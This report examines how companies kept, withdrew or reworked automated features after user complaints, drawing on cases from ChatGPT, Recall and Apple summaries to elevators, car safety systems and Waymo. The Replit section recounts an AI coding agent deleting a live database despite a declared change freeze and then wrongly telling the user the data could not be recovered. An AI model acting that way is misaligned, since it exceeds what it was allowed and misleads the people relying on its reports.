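OpenAI kept one kind of automatic model switching for subscribers despite protests. In September 2025 it began testing a system that moved emotional or sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model. After strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that the December change also ended this protection for free users, which OpenAI justified by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests. Subscribers still had automatic switching for safety a year after the protests. OpenAI has legal and ethical reasons to keep it whether or not users like it.

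### Recall and the Instagram images

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, as a main feature of a new class of Windows laptops. The software would take screenshots every few seconds and use AI to make them searchable, so that users could find a document or web page they half remembered. Microsoft planned to switch it on by default. Security researchers, including former Microsoft employee Kevin Beaumont, then showed that early versions stored the text from the screenshots in a database that malicious software could easily read. Britain's data protection regulator also asked Microsoft about the safeguards.

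On June 7, 2024, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and promised encryption and a check that the user was present before anyone could search its screenshots. A week later it postponed the release. Testers got Recall in November 2024, and the general release on the new laptops followed in April 2025, eleven months after the announcement.

Microsoft backed down on Recall before any customer had bought one of these laptops, so lost sales could not have forced the decision. It may still have feared them, since the first machines were due to go on sale on June 18. Critics objected to Recall on grounds of consent and privacy, and to a security flaw that better engineering could fix. Microsoft addressed both, but Recall still takes screenshots automatically once the laptop's owner has switched it on. People who write to that owner have no say in whether their messages are captured. In May 2025 Signal,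 a private messaging app, began blocking these screenshots by default in its Windows version.

Meta faced a similar dispute over consent in July 2026, after it released the image generator Muse Image in its Meta AI assistant on July 7. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person's likeness in a new picture. Meta required people to opt out of such use, and Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) described the central disagreement as whether companies should have to get their agreement first. The performers' union and Creative Artists Agency, which represents film stars, criticized the feature, according to SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new 'gross' AI feature*.

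Meta removed the tagging on July 10 through an update to its original announcement, according to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers* (2026). The company said it had meant to give people control over the use of their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark", Euronext's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* reports. Meta kept Muse Image and was preparing to offer it to advertisers within weeks. Clara Fulks, who runs a digital literacy consultancy, told SAN that people had misunderstood how much Meta had withdrawn.

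The tagging feature does not fit neatly into the definition of an autonomous feature. It did nothing that the person making the picture hadn't asked for, but Meta had decided in advance for the person in the picture, much as Google had when Buzz used people's email contacts to build a public network. The people pictured were Instagram users too, so Meta had a commercial reason to listen to them, especially to celebrities who attract other users. But actors and agencies can also sue over the use of a likeness, and three days is too short to learn much from usage figures. Press coverage and legal risk are therefore at least as likely to have forced the change as customers leaving.

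### Apple's news summaries

In late 2024 Apple began using AI to shorten notifications on the iPhone's lock screen. The software automatically combined several alerts from one app into a single line. In December the BBC complained that a summary of its alerts had falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the head of an insurance company, had shot himself. Other summaries falsely stated that Israel's prime minister had been arrested and that the darts player Luke Littler had won a championship whose final he had not yet played.

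Apple first said it would label the summaries more clearly. In mid-January 2025, about five weeks after the BBC's complaint, it paused them for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and it extended the pause to all users later that month. Summaries of messages and other notifications continued, now in italics to distinguish them from the original text. Apple also made it easier to turn off summaries for a single app from the lock screen.

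Apple restored news summaries in September 2025 with iOS 26. The feature became opt-in, as Recall had. iPhones now prompted users to choose which kinds of notification to summarize, and showed a warning beside the news category that a summary might change a headline's meaning.

The test for autocorrect explains why Apple treated news differently. A correct summary saves a few seconds of reading, but a wrong one can leave a reader who never opens the article believing that a man is dead. The summary also appeared under the BBC's name, so much of the harm fell on publishers. They were not the customers for the feature and could hardly withdraw their alerts from iPhones without losing readers, so they complained in public. Few iPhone owners are likely to have switched phones over false headlines. Apple later brought the summaries back, which suggests it thought people valued them, or at least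 that their absence left a gap in a heavily advertised set of AI features.

### Copilot buttons and LinkedIn's writing tool

Some AI features that companies cut back had never acted on their own. Microsoft had added buttons for its Copilot assistant to many Windows programs, including Notepad, a plain text editor long valued for its simplicity. A Copilot button does nothing until somebody clicks it, so removing one does not make the software less autonomous. Users complained about clutter and about Microsoft pushing a product they had not asked for. Clippy drew similar complaints, although a button is easier to ignore than an animated paper clip.

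In its March 2026 letter on Windows quality, Microsoft said it would reduce "unnecessary" Copilot entry points, beginning with Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool. In the following weeks, testers found that a menu called "writing tools" had replaced Notepad's Copilot button but kept the AI functions. This suggests that Microsoft thought people disliked Copilot's promotion more than its functions, though it may also have wanted to reduce complaints without giving up the features.

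LinkedIn offered a tool that rewrote members' posts with AI. In June 2025 its chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, told Bloomberg that the writing suggestions were less popular than he had expected. He thought people were more careful on LinkedIn because their posts serve as an online résumé, and being caught posting obviously AI-written text could hurt their standing with employers and clients. LinkedIn has reportedly replaced the tool with a proofreader that corrects drafts but mostly keeps the author's wording.

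From the beginning, members started the rewriting tool themselves and could reject its output, but many still did not want it. Roslansky's explanation suggests that their reluctance depended on the type of task rather than on whether they could approve the result. People seem to have welcomed help with spelling but been unwilling to hand over work that others would judge them by. His remarks are better evidence of market pressure than the public complaints about Copilot because LinkedIn could see its own usage figures, although it did not publish them.

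### Replit's agent and the deleted database

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An agent with permission to change things can do more harm than a chatbot that gives a bad answer. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with the agent from Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing it. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the application's database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data.

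Lemkin published what had happened, and within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began separating development databases from those used by live applications, so that an agent working on code could not reach the real data. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent would only plan and discuss. Replit later released this as Plan Mode, which lets users work out an approach before the agent changes any code.

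Lemkin's freeze had been an instruction to the agent, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. Plan Mode and the separated databases do not depend on the agent following instructions in the same way, but neither requires a person to approve each action. In Plan Mode the agent only advises, until the user lets it start building. Separating the databases limits the damage from a mistake without reducing the agent's freedom.

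In September 2025 Replit gave its agent more freedom by releasing Agent 3, which it advertised as able to work on its own for up to 200 minutes. The company evidently believed its customers wanted a more independent agent with better safeguards. One well-known customer and heavy press coverage prompted the July changes, so those changes are weak evidence of what most customers wanted. The launch of Agent 3 is probably better evidence, because Replit was competing with other companies for people who would pay for such work.

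### Buying, health data and daily briefings in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside a ChatGPT conversation. A few Shopify merchants joined in November. Shoppers controlled each purchase by tapping "Buy", confirming the delivery and payment details, and then paying. OpenAI stressed that every purchase needed explicit confirmation.

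In March 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI was scaling back checkout in ChatGPT and leaving payment to the merchants. OpenAI said that merchants could use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Its release notes for March 24 describe ways to discover and compare goods but do not mention payment. Reports attributed the change to the small number of participating merchants and to shoppers who looked at products in ChatGPT but bought them elsewhere.

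This was a commercial disappointment, not a rollback of autonomy, since the buyer had approved every order. It shows that human approval does not guarantee commercial success. Shoppers already trusted the checkout on the merchant's website, and approving a purchase inside a chat offered them little extra.

Agent purchases returned in a broader form in August 2026, when OpenAI allowed its ChatGPT Work agent to complete tasks on websites that require the user to sign in. The agent can fill in forms or book appointments, but OpenAI promises that it will still always ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as a payment.

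In another case, OpenAI made ChatGPT ask for permission less often. In September 2026, it changed the default for people newly connecting their medical records or fitness data. Previously, ChatGPT asked before using the data unless the user chose otherwise. Under the new default, it can use the data when relevant and asks only before sensitive actions, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the user's health. OpenAI said that more than 70% of users had already chosen not to be asked each time.

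That figure comes from people who had voluntarily connected their health records to a chatbot and presumably worried less about privacy than others. They may also have been tired of the requests, as users of coding agents often are when they stop approving each step. Up to 30% had not chosen to skip the requests, and new users like them will now have to change a setting to be asked. Still, this is one of the few cases where a company has published a usage figure to explain a reduction in human approval.

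OpenAI introduced Pulse, a daily briefing, in September 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan. Every night Pulse did research based on a user's past conversations, and it delivered the results in the morning without a request for any particular topic. In June 2026 OpenAI began to close Pulse and told users that they could instead set up a daily briefing as a scheduled task, which meant they had to request it and say what it should cover. OpenAI described this as moving the function into another feature and did not attribute it to complaints. By October the company was offering some subscribers "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and can text their owners unprompted.

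### Which features came back

| Feature | Acted without being asked? | Position after the retreat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT router | Yes | Gone for individual users except for safety; remains in business versions |
| Windows Recall | Yes | Returned in April 2025 as opt-in |
| Meta's Instagram tagging | Not for the person making the image; yes for the person shown | Withdrawn; the image generator stayed |
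| Apple's news summaries | Yes | Returned in September 2025, with a choice and a warning |
| Copilot buttons | No | Fewer buttons; some functions stayed |
| LinkedIn's rewriting tool | No | Reportedly replaced by a proofreader |
| Replit's agent | Yes, within a task the user had set | More autonomy, with separate databases and an optional planning mode |
| Instant Checkout | No | Payment moved to merchants; agents can buy with confirmation |
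| Pulse | Yes | Replaced by briefings that the user schedules |

When Recall and the news summaries returned, users had to consent once, after which the software again acted by itself. This satisfied the critics who had objected to the default, and the makers lost little because people who wanted the features could still have them. Requiring approval for every screenshot or summary would have made the features useless. Products still require approval for every action mainly where a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse, as with payments.

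The router is the exception, because individual users did not get it back even as an option. They had a one-tap alternative by then, and they noticed when the router's mistakes made them wait. Recall's users, by contrast, cannot practically take and label a screenshot every few seconds by hand. Whether users have an easy alternative may matter more to a feature's return than how strongly people complained at launch.

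## Automatic features that stayed despite complaints

A list of rollbacks leaves out features that survived complaints. Elevators without operators, Facebook's News Feed, automatic emergency braking, European speed warnings and driverless taxis all drew objections, and all are still in use. These examples are also hand-picked, so they can show how complaints fail but not how often. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published its own list of transport inventions that "initially raised eyebrows" and then became ordinary, starting with elevators, but it omits inventions that people kept rejecting.

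### Elevators without operators

Elevators once needed an operator to start the car, level it with each floor by hand and work the doors, and a mistake could kill a passenger. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the historian Lee Gray, dates the first push-button cars to the 1890s, in private houses and then small apartment buildings. An automatic elevator runs when somebody presses a button, but its controls also determine which other calls to answer on the way and, in later models, when to shut the doors, as operators once did.

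Riders are usually said to have resisted driverless elevators for half a century. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, dates the driverless elevator to 1900 and the public's acceptance of it to more than 50 years later. Gray told Henn that people walked into one, looked around for the operator and walked straight out again.

For most of that time, though, the equipment could not do the whole job. Early push-button cars answered one call at a time and stopped level with the floor only at low speeds, so they were little use in a tall office building during the morning rush. In 1925 engineers at Otis, the largest elevator maker, designed a system that stored calls and picked up everyone going the same way. The fully operatorless version still left riders to open and close the doors, and Gray notes that busy buildings typically did not use it. Some buildings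 used operators at rush hour and push buttons the rest of the day. Otis later put an electronic system into an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois, apparently after the war. According to Time's *Goods & Services*, the company said this made self-service practical in busy office buildings for the first time, and it cost only 2½% more to install than operator-run cars. Nervous riders therefore probably account for only a few years of the fifty-year delay.

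In 1954 Westinghouse installed an elevator with a recorded voice in a New York office building. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, also by Gray, quotes The New Yorker's description of self-service cars as something "which the public remains leery of". The magazine added that owners were buying automatic elevators and putting operators in them until tenants were brave enough to push the buttons. The voice reminded riders to choose a floor and asked them to let go of a door they were holding. If somebody pressed the red emergency button, it explained how to restart the car. Otis introduced its own talking elevator a year later. The New Yorker expected owners to silence the voice once people were used to riding alone. The red button stayed, so any rider could still override the automatic controls.

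Labor made owners impatient to reach that point. Operators had always been expensive. J. G. Morgan of Otis calculated in 1927 that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, at a total of about $4,000 a year. Time reported that 15,000 elevator operators and other building workers in New York went on strike in September 1945, tying up skyscrapers, including the Empire State Building. 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, the union's own account, says the strike lasted six days and cites reports that 1.5 million New Yorkers would neither cross the picket lines nor climb the stairs. The strike taught owners that operators could close a building as well as add to its costs, and Henn treats it as the turning point.

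Elevator operators did not disappear right away. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 68,000 in 1930, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970, so there were more five years after the strike than before the war. The decline was faster in New York. In 1963 the president of the building workers' union said that the city's operators had fallen from 35,000 to 10,000 since 1950, according to Realtime1960s, a site that retells news of the period. That is a drop of more than 70% in 13 years, against about 20% nationally during the 1950s, though the two counts may not cover quite the same workers. The gap is consistent with the strike having changed the minds of New York's landlords, although high wages and new office towers would also have encouraged automation. The economist James Bessen later checked the 270 occupations in the 1950 census and found that automation had since eliminated only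 the elevator operator (World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017)).

The complaint failed because landlords, not riders, bought the elevators. Landlords saved the operators' wages, and a tenant who wanted an operator would have had to move to another building. To keep tenants happy, landlords went on paying operators to sit in automatic cars, but they only had to do so until people lost their fear. Operators had also served as witnesses, and some riders never got that back. In 1963, some young women refused to board an empty car and waited until half a dozen people were in it. Some newer buildings had installed television cameras.

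### Facebook's News Feed

Facebook launched News Feed late on September 5, 2006. Until then, members had to look through one another's profiles to find out what was new, founder Mark Zuckerberg recalled in remarks reported by Fortune (2016). Members had not chosen News Feed, which put a constantly updated list of friends' activity on every member's homepage, or its companion feature, Mini-Feed, which listed each member's own activity on their profile.

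The Harvard Crimson reported that the main group protesting Facebook's feed, which a Northwestern University student had started on a whim, had 284,000 members on September 6 and over 744,000 some days later. Facebook had about 9 million members at the time, according to Pepperdine Graphic, another student newspaper, so roughly one in twelve had joined. *Facebook's feeds cause privacy concerns*, in The Amherst Student, reported that many of them said the feed made online stalking easier.

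Facebook made concessions within three days, but only on privacy. Facebook (2006) announced a page of settings that let members stop the feeds from reporting actions such as commenting on a photo, adding a friend, removing their relationship status or leaving a group. "We really messed this one up", Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter, blaming poor explanation and poor controls. None of the settings removed News Feed from the homepage, and the feeds kept reporting automatically on members who left the settings alone. According to International Business Times, the organizers said the changes met most of their basic complaints.

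Google, by contrast, gave up automatic following in Buzz. One difference is that Buzz could reveal whom people emailed, which outsiders had no way of knowing. News Feed repeated things that friends could already find on a profile and, according to InternetNews' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem*, could still find there after a member had blocked the story. The protesters still had a fair objection, since information that takes an evening of snooping to collect is more private in practice than a list delivered to everyone, but better settings could largely address it.

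Students also had no equivalent site to switch to. MySpace was far bigger, with 110 million members, but Facebook was more popular at most colleges, and anyone who left alone left their friends behind. Three-quarters of a million people protested on Facebook itself, which suggests the company was not losing them as users. Zuckerberg thanked the protesters and observed that News Feed had helped their groups grow by showing people when their friends joined one.

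In 2016 Zuckerberg said of the feed that "we kind of take it for granted". He is not a neutral judge, and members had no Facebook without a feed to compare it with. Still, the organizers settled quickly, which suggests that most of them wanted control over what the feed reported and did not much mind the feed itself.

### Automatic braking and speed warnings

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. Drivers usually complain that it sometimes brakes when there is no danger. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised US safety officials that they would make it standard. In the US, carmakers have largely removed the off switch or made the system turn itself back on at each start. European Union law requires it on new cars. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, describes a minimum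 operating range of 10 to 60 kilometers per hour in *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026).

Drivers can't judge automatic emergency braking well. They remember its false alarms, but it is hard for them to tell whether it prevented a crash or they would have avoided one anyway. Buyers who dislike the system can't easily find a car without it either, because every carmaker has fitted it, either to keep a promise or to comply with a law.

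Intelligent speed assistance is more of a nuisance because it warns drivers far more often. It works out the speed limit from GPS and cameras that read road signs, and shows a warning when the car exceeds it. Some models also chime, make the accelerator pedal vibrate or stop the driver from accelerating until the speed drops. The EU has required it on new models since 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024. A driver can switch it off, but according to Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently*, it turns back on every time the car is restarted. Somebody who makes two trips a day would have to switch it off more than 700 times a year. Steve Gooding of the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, expected many motorists to tire of this and "just learn to live with it".

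Jack Cousens of the AA, a British motoring association, pointed out that most versions of speed assistance are advisory and leave the driver in control of the speed. But the driver can't turn the system off permanently. Engine stop-start in the United States reset in the same way, but carmakers earned a credit for that, whereas EU law requires the reset for speed assistance. Britain requires speed assistance only in Northern Ireland, but carmakers also fit it to cars for the rest of the country because they build so many for the EU.

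The rule may have lasted partly because drivers can temporarily turn the speed warning off. A driver who can silence it with a button has less to protest about than one whose seat-belt interlock kept the car from starting, even if the warning is more annoying over a year.

Carmakers have resisted European safety rules more effectively than drivers have. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a ten-year freeze on new safety requirements for electric cars up to 4.2 meters long. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which opposes the freeze, says the industry asked for it because of development costs. The proposal would still require automatic braking and speed assistance on these cars. The EU is due to review its vehicle safety rules in 2027, and ETSC is asking for more accurate speed assistance, among other changes.

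### Why safety raters marked down irritating cars

Drivers' complaints did reach Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe and gives them star ratings, and ANCAP, its counterpart in Australia and New Zealand. The two introduced shared criteria in 2026. Euro NCAP (2025) acknowledged that driver assistance had been criticized for "annoying warnings or intrusive interventions". It said it would test these systems on real roads as well as on the track, and count smooth, intuitive steering assistance toward the score. For the first time, testers would also drive on public roads to check whether a car displays the right speed limit.

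ANCAP now deducts marks for intrusive or badly calibrated systems, according to Smy in *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here*. Testers measure how quickly the steering reacts when lane support comes on, how aggressively the car moves within its lane and how much effort the driver needs to override an unwarranted correction. Carla Hoorweg, ANCAP's chief executive, said such systems should "not surprise or compete with the driver".

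Neither body asked for less automation. The same criteria test automatic braking in more situations, including crashes with motorcyclists, and give credit to cars that can stop themselves safely when the driver stops responding. The two positions are consistent because the raters want to reduce deaths and serious injuries, and a system that the driver has switched off prevents none. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aggressive lane-keeping system would prevent 40 of every 100 crashes if every driver left it on, but half of them turn it off, so it prevents 20. A gentler system that would prevent only 30, but that nine drivers in ten leave on, prevents 27. On this reasoning, irritation is a safety defect, and the remedy is a better system rather than one that waits for approval, because there is no time to ask the driver half a second before a collision.

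The criteria also offer carmakers a way to make assistance systems less annoying without weakening them. To get the highest ratings, a car must continuously track the driver's eyes and head and adjust the sensitivity of these systems to what it detects. It can then hold back when the driver is watching the road and step in sooner when the driver is looking at a phone.

Carmakers do seem to care about these scores. Euro NCAP assessed an unusually high number of cars in 2025, just before the new regime began, which ETSC took as a sign that makers were responding strategically. ETSC also warned, in *Euro NCAP* (2026), that a voluntary rating is no substitute for a law. Annoyed drivers had little effect as buyers, since every new car beeped. They had some effect once cars lost rating points for annoying them, and the resulting automation should be easier to live with.

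### Robotaxis

In the cities where Waymo operates, people can usually still take a taxi with a human driver instead of a driverless one. Ridership is therefore a better test of what people prefer than the use of elevators that landlords chose or speed warnings that the law requires.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has grown very quickly by that test. The first figure below is from *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh), and the rest are from a compilation by FutureSearch.

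| Date | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| Early February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| Late March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 17, 2026 | "Over half a million" |

Growth in the published figure has stalled since spring, even though Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses California's more precise official data and reports a record 1,528,823 rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's, and cars drove 47.9% of their miles with no rider, up from 41.1%, possibly because the fleet is growing faster than demand.

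The summer was also weak because Waymo's cars had left the freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway rides in late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways from November 11, and the company paused freeway rides in its other markets too, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo was still providing more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

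The state's complaints did hurt Waymo, but riders seem to have wanted more of the service. When it shrank to surface streets, ridership in California fell by about 9% from June's level in July and August, then rose by about a quarter in September. The figures show that many people will accept a car without a driver when they have a choice. They don't show that most passengers prefer one, because they leave out people who would never get in, and Waymo's rides remain a small part of urban travel.

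Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is a contrasting case. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money the business would need in an increasingly competitive market. A California Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

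Cruise, too, shut down for reasons other than customer backlash. A regulator lost trust in it and took its cars off the road, and its owner then stopped funding it. Waymo has also had serious incidents. Two federal agencies are investigating one from January 2026, in which a child was struck near a school, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo has responded by issuing recalls and publishing data. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had. That is the company's own comparison, but the state's figures also appear to have improved. Hubbard counts 201 collisions of any severity in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, although the cars drove 18% further.

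As with drones near airports, some of the people at risk are not customers. A highway worker in a closed lane cannot protest by refusing to ride and can only complain to the authorities. Waymo can return to California's freeways once it satisfies the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

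## Usage records and surveys

Waymo's ride counts show how many people choose a service they could do without. For a feature built into a product people already own, the closest equivalent is the activation rate, which is the share of products with the feature that have it turned on. Activation rates include owners who never complain, but they don't show why the feature is on. An owner who likes it looks the same in the data as one who never found the switch to turn it off.

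### Lane systems in cars brought in for service

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, has recorded three times which safety features are switched on in cars. An observer checks each car when a customer leaves it at a dealership for service. Observers don't question drivers, so the results don't depend on drivers' memory or their wish to sound careful. In 2016 and 2023, observers included only systems that keep their last setting between trips, because a system that turns back on at every start doesn't show whether the driver wants it on.

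They focused mainly on two kinds of lane system. A lane-departure warning beeps, vibrates or flashes when the car drifts over a line and the driver has not signaled. It is advisory, since the driver does the steering. Lane-departure prevention turns the wheel slightly, or brakes lightly on one side, to bring the car back. This makes it an autonomous feature, though the driver can override it.

| Year | Cars observed | Lane system on | Front crash warning or braking on |
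|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 265 Hondas | 33% | All but one car |
| 2016 | 983 cars from nine makers | 51% | 93% |
| 2023 | 2,384 cars from six makers | 87% | 96% (of 293 cars) |

IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) describes the first two counts, and Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) report the third in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*. The last column is based on few cars in 2023 because by then most makers had removed the off switch for automatic braking or made it reset.

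The rise from 51% to 87% exaggerates the change in drivers' behavior. In 2023 the observers spent twice as long at Mazda and Volvo dealerships as at the others, so those two makes supplied 60% of the cars. They also had the highest rates, at 99% and 93%. If each make counts equally, the average is 77% for all six makes and 68% without Mazda and Volvo. Some of the increase is real, since Ford, Honda and Volvo drivers all left steering systems on more often in 2023 than in 2016. All ten dealerships were in the Washington, DC, area, where people are richer and better educated than the national average, and the makers had agreed to take part.

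The systems had also become harder to switch off. In 2016 a single button turned off the lane system in every model except the Volvo XC90, which required several steps in a menu. The lane system was on in 86% of XC90s, far above the average. By 2023 slightly more than half the cars used a menu, and the lane system was on in 93% of those, compared with 81% of cars with a button. After allowing for make, age, mileage and the type of system, Cox and colleagues found that a menu made a car 15% more likely to have its lane system on. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Aimee Cox said the new designs were "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying".

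A maker can therefore raise its activation rate without pleasing drivers, so the rate is a good measure of market pressure only where drivers can easily turn the system off. When drivers are content with a system, though, the type of switch seems to make little difference. Some Mazdas had a button that kept its setting, while others had a menu and a button whose setting lasted one trip. The lane system was off in 1% of the first group and none of the second.

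### Steering stayed on more often than beeping

The counts suggest that drivers prefer a car that steers to one that only warns them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly wanted to keep decisions for themselves. In 2016, when warning-only systems were the most common type, cars whose lane system could steer were 35% more likely to have it on. The 2023 figure was 54%, but it is less reliable because only 22 cars in that count had a warning alone. Twelve were Mazdas, all with the warning on, and ten were Hyundais, of which one had it on.

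The 2,362 cars in the 2023 count that could both warn and steer provide a better test. Steering was on in 76% of them, only the warning was on in 11%, and both were off in 13%. Ford was the exception, with 42% of its cars set to warn only and 35% set to steer. Factory settings may account for some of this, since many owners never change them.

One reason is how often the warnings go off. A lane-departure warning goes off whenever a driver changes lanes without signaling, which may happen many times on a trip with no danger. In 2016, systems that vibrated the seat or the wheel were on in 54% of cars, compared with 46% for systems that beeped. In an earlier field test that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. Hyundai and Kia, which still relied mainly on sound in 2023, had the two lowest activation rates.

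How well a system steers also matters to drivers. IIHS engineers made four cars drift out of their lanes at 50 miles per hour, according to Automotive Fleet's *Why Drivers Deactivate Lane Departure Prevention Systems* (2019). A Volvo S90 never crossed a solid line by more than 35 centimeters, and a Chevrolet Malibu stayed within that limit in 80% of trials. A Honda Accord and a Ford Fusion did so in fewer than 20%. The Volvo and the Malibu steered earlier and more gently. In 2016, drivers had left the systems on more often in the makes whose systems steered earlier.

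These results are evidence against a general preference for advisory designs, but they concern a very small transfer of authority. The lane correction lasts a moment, and the driver can overrule it by holding the wheel. Someone who welcomes that may still refuse a car that drives itself.

### Speed alerts: what drivers said and what they did

Lane systems can be compared only with each other, but IIHS has both a survey and a count for speed warnings. *ISA in the USA?* (Reagan and Cicchino, June 2024) surveyed 1,802 US drivers. More than 60% would accept a sound and a visual signal when they exceeded the speed limit, and would be open to keeping the warning on. About half would not mind a stiffer accelerator pedal or an automatic cap on speed, according to IIHS's *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows* (2024).

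Of the 763 cars at the dealerships that could sound an alert for speeding, 14% had it on. This is very different from the survey figure, but the gap doesn't show that people say one thing and do another, because the two figures describe different people, alerts and starting points.

FenderBender's *Drivers would welcome anti speeding tech, survey shows* reports that the survey divided drivers from across the country into three groups, only one of which answered questions about warnings. If the groups were equal, that group had roughly 600 people. The count covered Washington-area dealerships, and 580 of the 763 cars were Volvos.

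The alert in the car may also have been stricter than the one people had in mind. In the survey, 80% would accept a sound at 10 miles per hour over the limit, but only 30% at one or two over. Mazda's factory setting triggered the alert at any speed above the limit. Drivers who had turned the sound on were more likely than those with only a visual warning to have set the alert to start at 10 or more miles per hour over.

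The default probably explains most of the rest. The manual for one Mazda model shows that the car shipped with the speed limit displayed and the warning off. Only 2% of Mazdas had the sound on. Among the 19 Hyundais and Kias that could make a sound, 16 had it on, but that is too few cars to show much. When a feature is off by default, a low rate mainly shows that few people went looking for it, as when under 1% of free ChatGPT users chose a reasoning model. That is much weaker evidence of dislike than a low rate for a feature that is on by default.

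A silent, visual speed warning did far better and was on in 70% of 1,214 cars. It is also advisory, so the problem with advisory features seems to be the interruption, as it was with Clippy, rather than leaving the decision to the driver. However, drivers can easily miss a silent warning.

### What drivers say they switch off

Three European surveys asked drivers directly. The British consumer organization Which? commissioned a poll of 1,561 car owners in January 2025, weighted to represent the population. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, commissioned MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), which collected 13,374 responses through national clubs. The German Road Safety Council surveyed more than 500 truck drivers, and ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German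 survey* (2026) summarizes the results.

The first three columns of figures show the share of drivers who said they switched a feature off. The last shows the share of cars in which IIHS found the feature switched off.

| Feature | UK car owners | FIA survey | German truck drivers | IIHS count, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 42% | 31% | 56% | 13% |
| Speed assistance | 46% | No figure | 16% | 30% (visual warning) |
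| Emergency braking | 34% | No figure | 5% | 7% |
| Adaptive cruise control | No figure | 13% | 15% | No figure |

Much of the gap between the British answers and the American count comes from the wording of the British question. Which? asked whether people switched a feature off at least some of the time, and 54% said they did with at least one of five features. A driver who turns off lane keeping on one trip in ten counts toward that 54%, but an observer would find the system on nine times out of ten. Many European systems also turn back on each time the car starts, so a British driver who dislikes one may still sometimes leave it on.

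Even so, European drivers are clearly less happy with lane keeping than one would expect from the American counts. Roads may be part of the reason. In the FIA survey, dissatisfied users of lane keeping outnumbered fully satisfied ones by 24 percentage points on country roads and by 7.5 on highways. One driver told Which? that her Hyundai swerved when she crossed the center line to get around parked cars. The American finding is also only that drivers prefer steering to beeping, and they could do so while wanting neither on a narrow lane.

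In the FIA survey, the most common reason for switching off lane keeping was that it intervened unpleasantly (54%), followed by poor reliability (33%) and unpleasant warnings (28%). When asked what would improve it, 45% wanted more precision. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car ahead, was much more popular, with 69% using it often or always. Drivers turn it on themselves, whereas lane keeping intervenes without the driver starting it. That difference may contribute to adaptive cruise control's popularity, but a system that works well on a motorway would be popular anyway.

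The FIA survey is large, but 92% of the answers came from Germany, Austria and Denmark, and respondents were mostly frequent drivers with an interest in technology. People who felt very familiar with lane keeping rated it 3.49 out of 5, compared with 1.80 among those who did not know it well. MdynamiX therefore recommends better training. The causation could also plausibly run the other way, since people who dislike a system don't spend time learning it.

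Fewer than 40% of respondents said driver assistance had determined which car they bought. Most people are therefore unlikely to switch brands because they dislike lane keeping, and carmakers learn of the dislike mainly through complaints and surveys. Truck drivers have even less influence as buyers, because their employers usually choose the vehicle.

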